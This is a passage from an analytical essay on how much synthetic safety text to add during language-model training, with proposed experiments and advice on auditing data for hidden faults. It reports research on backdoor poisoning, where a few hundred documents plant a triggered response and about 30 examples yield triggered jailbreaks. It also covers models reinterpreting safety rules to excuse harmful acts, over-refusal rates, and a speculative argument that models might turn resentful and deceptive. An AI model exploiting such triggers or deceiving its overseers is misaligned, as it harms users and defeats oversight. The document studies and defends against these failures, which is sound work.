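The best dose also did not carry over to other models in the same family. The same setup had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests but hardly changed the rate of risky advice. By contrast, Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents in every model size they tried.

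*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used an invented task in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. The study midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favour the same crew. In new cases where the two conflict, a 110-billion-parameter model midtrained on 190 million tokens followed the charter 90% of the time.

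Larger doses strengthened this preference only weakly, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect at any dose up to 50 million tokens. A few contrary examples had a much larger effect. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew, the rate at which the 110-billion-parameter model showed the preference fell from 90% to 13%. In most models, more midtraining gave little or no protection against such examples. A developer may therefore gain more from removing contradictory examples from the post-training data than from writing another hundred million tokens of documents.

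The model trained with the 2% of contrary examples still discussed and endorsed the charter in ordinary chats about as often as before. A developer who judges a dose by asking the model about its values could miss the change completely, so the test has to measure what the model does.

### A fixed amount or a fixed share

Tice and colleagues got good results from 500 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI late in training. Suppose that a developer wants to copy this dose in a much longer midtraining stage:

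- 500 million tokens in a stage of 50 billion is 1%
- 500 million tokens in a stage of 1 trillion is 0.05%
- 1% of 1 trillion tokens is 10 billion

Keeping the amount of safety data fixed takes about 680,000 documents of the length Tice and colleagues used, while keeping its share fixed takes about 13.6 million.

To find out which rule is right, researchers would have to change only the amount of ordinary text and keep the model and the safety documents the same. None of the studies of broad conduct in the table did this. Tice and colleagues used one corpus size, Minder and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together, and the two dose sweeps varied the safety text itself. In a second experiment, *Stress-testing* tried another possible rule, scaling the dose with the number of parameters. Its documents about an invented programming language totaled 50 million tokens, and the largest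 model's dose was four times that. During fine-tuning, models of every size then made less use of the language's rules that were missing from the fine-tuning examples, so the result doesn't support scaling the dose with parameters either.

Under the counting model, the safety dose should grow with the amount of contrary text, which need not grow in proportion to the corpus. For example, a 50-billion-token stage might contain 5 million tokens of text that conflicts with the intended conduct, while a trillion-token stage, longer mainly because of added code and mathematics, might contain 20 million. At 100 safety tokens per contrary token, the dose would rise from 500 million tokens to 2 billion. A fixed amount would stay at 500 million, and a fixed share of 1% would rise to 10 billion. These figures are invented, and contrary text is hard to identify, but a developer can at least check what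 the extra data consists of, since adding a trillion tokens of chat logs could call for a much larger safety dose than adding a trillion tokens of proofs.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the effect depends on safety text's share of the training data, but the developer keeps the amount fixed in a larger run, the text will have less effect than it did in the smaller one. Post-training could hide this shortfall in the situations it covers. Once the developer notices the shortfall, repairing it takes fairly little extra training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a final 1 billion tokens, half of them safety text, and adding that many tokens to a trillion-token stage would lengthen it by only 0.1%.

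If the amount of safety data matters rather than its share, a developer who keeps the share fixed may add 10 billion tokens when 9.5 billion of them contribute little. Someone has to generate and check those extra tokens, and they displace other text. They may also reduce general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the finished models of Tice and colleagues averaged 49% without the added text, 47% with 500 million tokens added late in training, and 45% with 5.5 billion added throughout. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so these gaps could partly be noise, though they point in the expected direction.

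A shortfall of safety data is easier to correct than an excess, so it makes sense to start with a moderate amount and add more only if there is evidence that it would help. A developer could train short branches from a nearly finished base model with, for example, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion tokens of safety text. The developer should put each branch through the planned post-training before comparing them. If the largest dose improves scores only on tests that resemble the safety text, more of the same text is unlikely to help elsewhere.

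### A proposed experiment

A paired experiment could directly test whether the dose needed for a triggered response predicts the dose needed for a general one. The numbers in the proposal below are illustrative.

The researchers would pick one harmless behaviour that suits almost any conversation, such as saying, before giving advice, which fact would most change it. This behaviour is rare in ordinary text, so there would be plenty of counterexamples. One set of documents would show an assistant doing this everywhere, and a second set would show it doing this only when a rare marker appears. Apart from the marker, the two sets should be as similar as possible in length, topics and wording.

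They would add 100, 250, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of these documents to corpora of 10, 40 and 160 billion tokens, keeping the model at 1 billion parameters. With three random seeds for each combination, this takes 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 90 pretraining runs and 6.3 trillion tokens. That is slightly more text than Olmo 3's pretraining used, but the model is small. A few extra runs with a larger model on the same corpora would show whether model size affects the result.

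The design also needs control documents with the same form but an irrelevant subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents about a special mode in which the AI system steers every conversation to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others in which the mode changes nothing. These three kinds also reduced misbehaviour after fine-tuning, on average by 9 points for risky advice and 13 points on the broader tests. Without such a control, researchers could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the behaviour the documents describe.

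After a short standard SFT stage without the target behaviour, the team would measure each model three times:

- on new questions like those in the documents
- on distant tasks, such as reviewing code or working through a company's emails
- on both again, after fine-tuning on an unrelated and harmless subject

Models trained with the marker would get each test with it, without it and with something similar in its place. The last version matters because a marker does not always confine a behaviour to prompts that contain it. When O'Brien and colleagues told their fine-tuned model in plain English that it was in "sandbox mode", without using the special token, risky advice rose from 21% to 38%. With the word "quarantine", which is closer to the token's meaning, it rose to 51%.

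For each corpus size, the researchers would find the smallest number of documents that produces the behaviour on 80% of test prompts. Suppose the marked version needs 250 documents in all three corpora. The table shows what different results for the unmarked version would mean.

| Interpretation | Needed in 10 billion tokens | In 40 billion | In 160 billion | Ratio to the marked dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
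| The triggered dose predicts the general one | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| A stable conversion factor exists | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10 |
| No stable relation | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10, 40 and 160 |

If the factor is stable, a developer could cheaply measure the marked dose on a new model and multiply it by ten to estimate the unmarked dose. In the last row, the unmarked dose is a fixed share of the corpus, so a developer could still plan for it, but couldn't predict it from the marked dose. The relation would also fail if the unmarked behaviour never reached 80% on distant tasks at any dose, or if a second behaviour gave a very different ratio. The experiment needs to be repeated with at least one other behaviour, because the doses for different backdoors already range from about 30 examples to 1,000 or more.

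The answer could easily differ between the three measurements. A conversion factor might hold for questions close to the documents but fail on distant tasks, where OpenAI's 340 million tokens had no clear effect. The marked dose would then predict how much text it takes to teach a response, but not how widely the response will generalize.

### Variety, balance and replay

The content of safety data can change how much of it a developer needs. Going from 500 million to 10 billion tokens means writing about 13 million more documents. If those documents describe the same few thousand scenarios, they add repetition but little coverage.

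O'Brien and colleagues compared four sets of documents: one about risky advice, one about AI systems acting on their own against people's wishes, one about misuse by malicious users, and an equal mixture of all three. They then used RL that rewarded dangerous advice, and repeated each run with several random seeds. Only the mixture kept misconduct outside the marked mode close to zero every time. Even the set about risky advice, the behaviour that RL rewarded, failed at least once. The team could not tell whether the mixture worked better because it covered more kinds of misconduct or simply because its documents were more diverse.

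Explaining the reasons for a rule is another way to get more from the same number of tokens. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three sets of guidelines with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added reasons, and one added many detailed subrules. The training data derived from each had the same number of tokens. Both additions improved conduct on the email-agent tests and reduced how often the model reinterpreted its safety rules to excuse a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

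Documents may need worked examples as well as explanations. The charter in the trading task had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples covered only five. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. When the *Stress-testing* team replaced worked examples of those two clauses with the same amount of general description, the gains shrank. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for their harmful command, which lasted better when documents described it. But their command was a fixed string, whereas a clause about crews has to be applied to new numbers each time. Including both kinds of text seems prudent until someone compares them for safety behaviour more broadly.

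The right total also depends on the balance of harmful and harmless prompts. In the sweep by Zhao and colleagues, over-refusal doubled when the unsafe share rose from 25% to 50%, so a developer who doubles the number of refusals should also add helpful answers to harmless requests. A larger refusal dose therefore requires more additional examples than the extra refusals alone.

Replay also adds to the number of training tokens, and it serves two purposes. O'Brien and colleagues mixed their documents one to one with general pretraining text to protect the model's existing abilities, as did the *Stress-testing* team. With that mixture, a dose of 300 million tokens takes 600 million tokens of training. OpenAI used no such mixture, which is another difference between its experiment and the others. Later in training, a developer replays safety data instead, and a 5% share was enough in the chemistry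 experiment by Minder and colleagues. It makes sense to reserve part of the safety data for that stage.

### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of starting points. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using material from Safety Pretraining. This material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and harmful text turned into requests with refusals. In one version of the data, they also inserted a special tag at about one in twenty token positions in harmful text.

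Three models began training on this material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Before that, they trained only on text that a filter had rated safe, as a fourth model did throughout.

Sam and colleagues generated some answers by ordinary sampling from the ten most probable next tokens. They generated others with SafeBeam, which writes several continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the harmful-content tag. SafeBeam therefore depends on a learned link between a rare tag and harmful text, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. The table shows which starting point gave the best results.

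| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning that included safety data | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with a suffix optimized to break the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Harmless requests | 0% or 20%, by a small margin | Early starts gave more refusals but more helpful answers |

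The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Tice and colleagues similarly found that good examples helped more than removing text about AI. A model apparently has to learn something about harmful material to avoid it reliably.

Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores were 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for safe text only. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly when they used the internal activity of models that started early, particularly when the data contained tags. That would help explain why SafeBeam usually worked better with an early start.

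For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, so that it can connect safety material to concepts it already has. If it sees safety material too early, it might learn shallow rules. They did not test this explanation.

Starting safety data later also means the model gets less of it. If the data made up a constant share of the text once it began, the 20% start gave four fifths of the full dose and the 60% start two fifths. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter in its own right, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But O'Brien and colleagues also found a peak in the middle when they varied only the amount, which weakens this argument. The better results at 20% and 60% could come from a better dose, better timing or both. A run that fitted the full dose into the last 80% of pretraining would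 help separate the two.

Starting after about 20% is still a reasonable default for refusal under ordinary sampling, since it was among the best choices at all three stages of training. It may not suit other goals. Minder and colleagues found that models made better choices in moral dilemmas when value comments began with the first token, while Tice and colleagues got nearly as good results on AI dilemmas by adding text late. Developers who care most about a model's values in unfamiliar situations have some reason to start at the beginning, though anyone repairing an existing model can only start late.

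### Checking safety data for hidden faults

In the backdoor experiments, a few hundred poisoned web pages were enough to plant a triggered response, so a few hundred faulty documents in a large safety dataset might accidentally do the same. Developers generate safety documents in bulk from templates, and a mistake in one template could put the same odd phrase before the same bad response hundreds of times.

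A larger dataset may contain more copies of a defect, and the extra data does not dilute them. If one document in 10,000 is defective, a set of 680,000 documents contains 68 copies and a set of 13.6 million contains 1,360. Only the larger set exceeds the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor that produces gibberish. This is another possible drawback of choosing a fixed share of safety data.

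Reading a random sample is a poor way to find such faults. If a fraction f of documents is faulty, a reviewer who reads n of them finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/f. With 250 faulty documents, the reviewer would have to read about 8,000 documents from the smaller set or 163,000 from the larger one. Even then, the reviewer might mistake a single faulty document for a harmless error.

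Automated review of each document can also miss a backdoor, because the danger comes from a pattern repeated across documents. A developer therefore needs to search the whole set as well for unusual strings that recur, and check whether the same kind of response follows them. Comparing the output of each template and each generating model would help trace a fault to its source. Checking the data before training is much easier than looking for an unknown trigger in the finished model.

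The figure of 250 is not a safe limit for this kind of check, because about 30 fine-tuning examples were enough to produce triggered jailbreaks. Faulty examples can also do damage without a trigger, as the 164 contrary examples in the trading task did. Post-training datasets are smaller and each example has more effect, so they deserve the closest inspection.

### Whether a large dose could backfire

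*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay that its author labels speculative, argues that models much more capable than today's will recognize synthetic safety documents as fabricated. These documents are machine-written stories and articles that nothing else in the training data refers to. The essay cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models implicitly learned how reliable documents were and used their content accordingly.

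A model that noticed millions of invented documents might conclude that its developers had tried to give it a false picture of the world. If it then identified with the fictional character of a child who rebels after discovering that their parents lied, as in *The Matrix*, the data meant to make it trustworthy would make it resentful and prone to deception. This effect would appear only in very capable models, so good results with current models would not be evidence against it. The author prefers honest material, such as a constitution that states principles without inventing facts.

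One commenter replies that there is no evidence for this, and that a model that starts without a good disposition seems more likely to resent its later training. The commenter adds that developers do not have to deceive the model, because they can state in the documents that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. The author supports this as a low-effort precaution.

The reader also cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that a source's stated reliability made little difference to whether models adopted beliefs from synthetic documents. The author answers that the same study found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were brittle, and that it used only about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion for alignment pretraining. The 11 billion figure overstates the gap because it combines the documents about good AI with those about bad AI. Tice and colleagues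 trained no model on both sets, so their largest dose was about 5.5 billion tokens, still about 275 times as much as Slocum and colleagues used.

Another reader doubts that a model could react this way during pretraining, when it has little awareness of its own situation. The model would have to recall the documents in detail later and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text in its training data, and by then the documents would already have given RL a good starting point. The author thinks a model could still treat these documents differently because they appear to describe the world, whereas synthetic mathematics problems do not. The same reader also asks whether developers could instead repeat real documents that encourage cooperation, but suspects there may be too few.

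The objection depends on several steps that no experiment has tested together, so it is a weak reason to avoid synthetic safety text altogether, but it counts slightly against using ten billion tokens where a few hundred million would do. Labelling is also easy to test. A developer already training branches with different doses could add one in which every document states what it is and why it exists, then compare how it and an unlabelled branch at the same dose behave.
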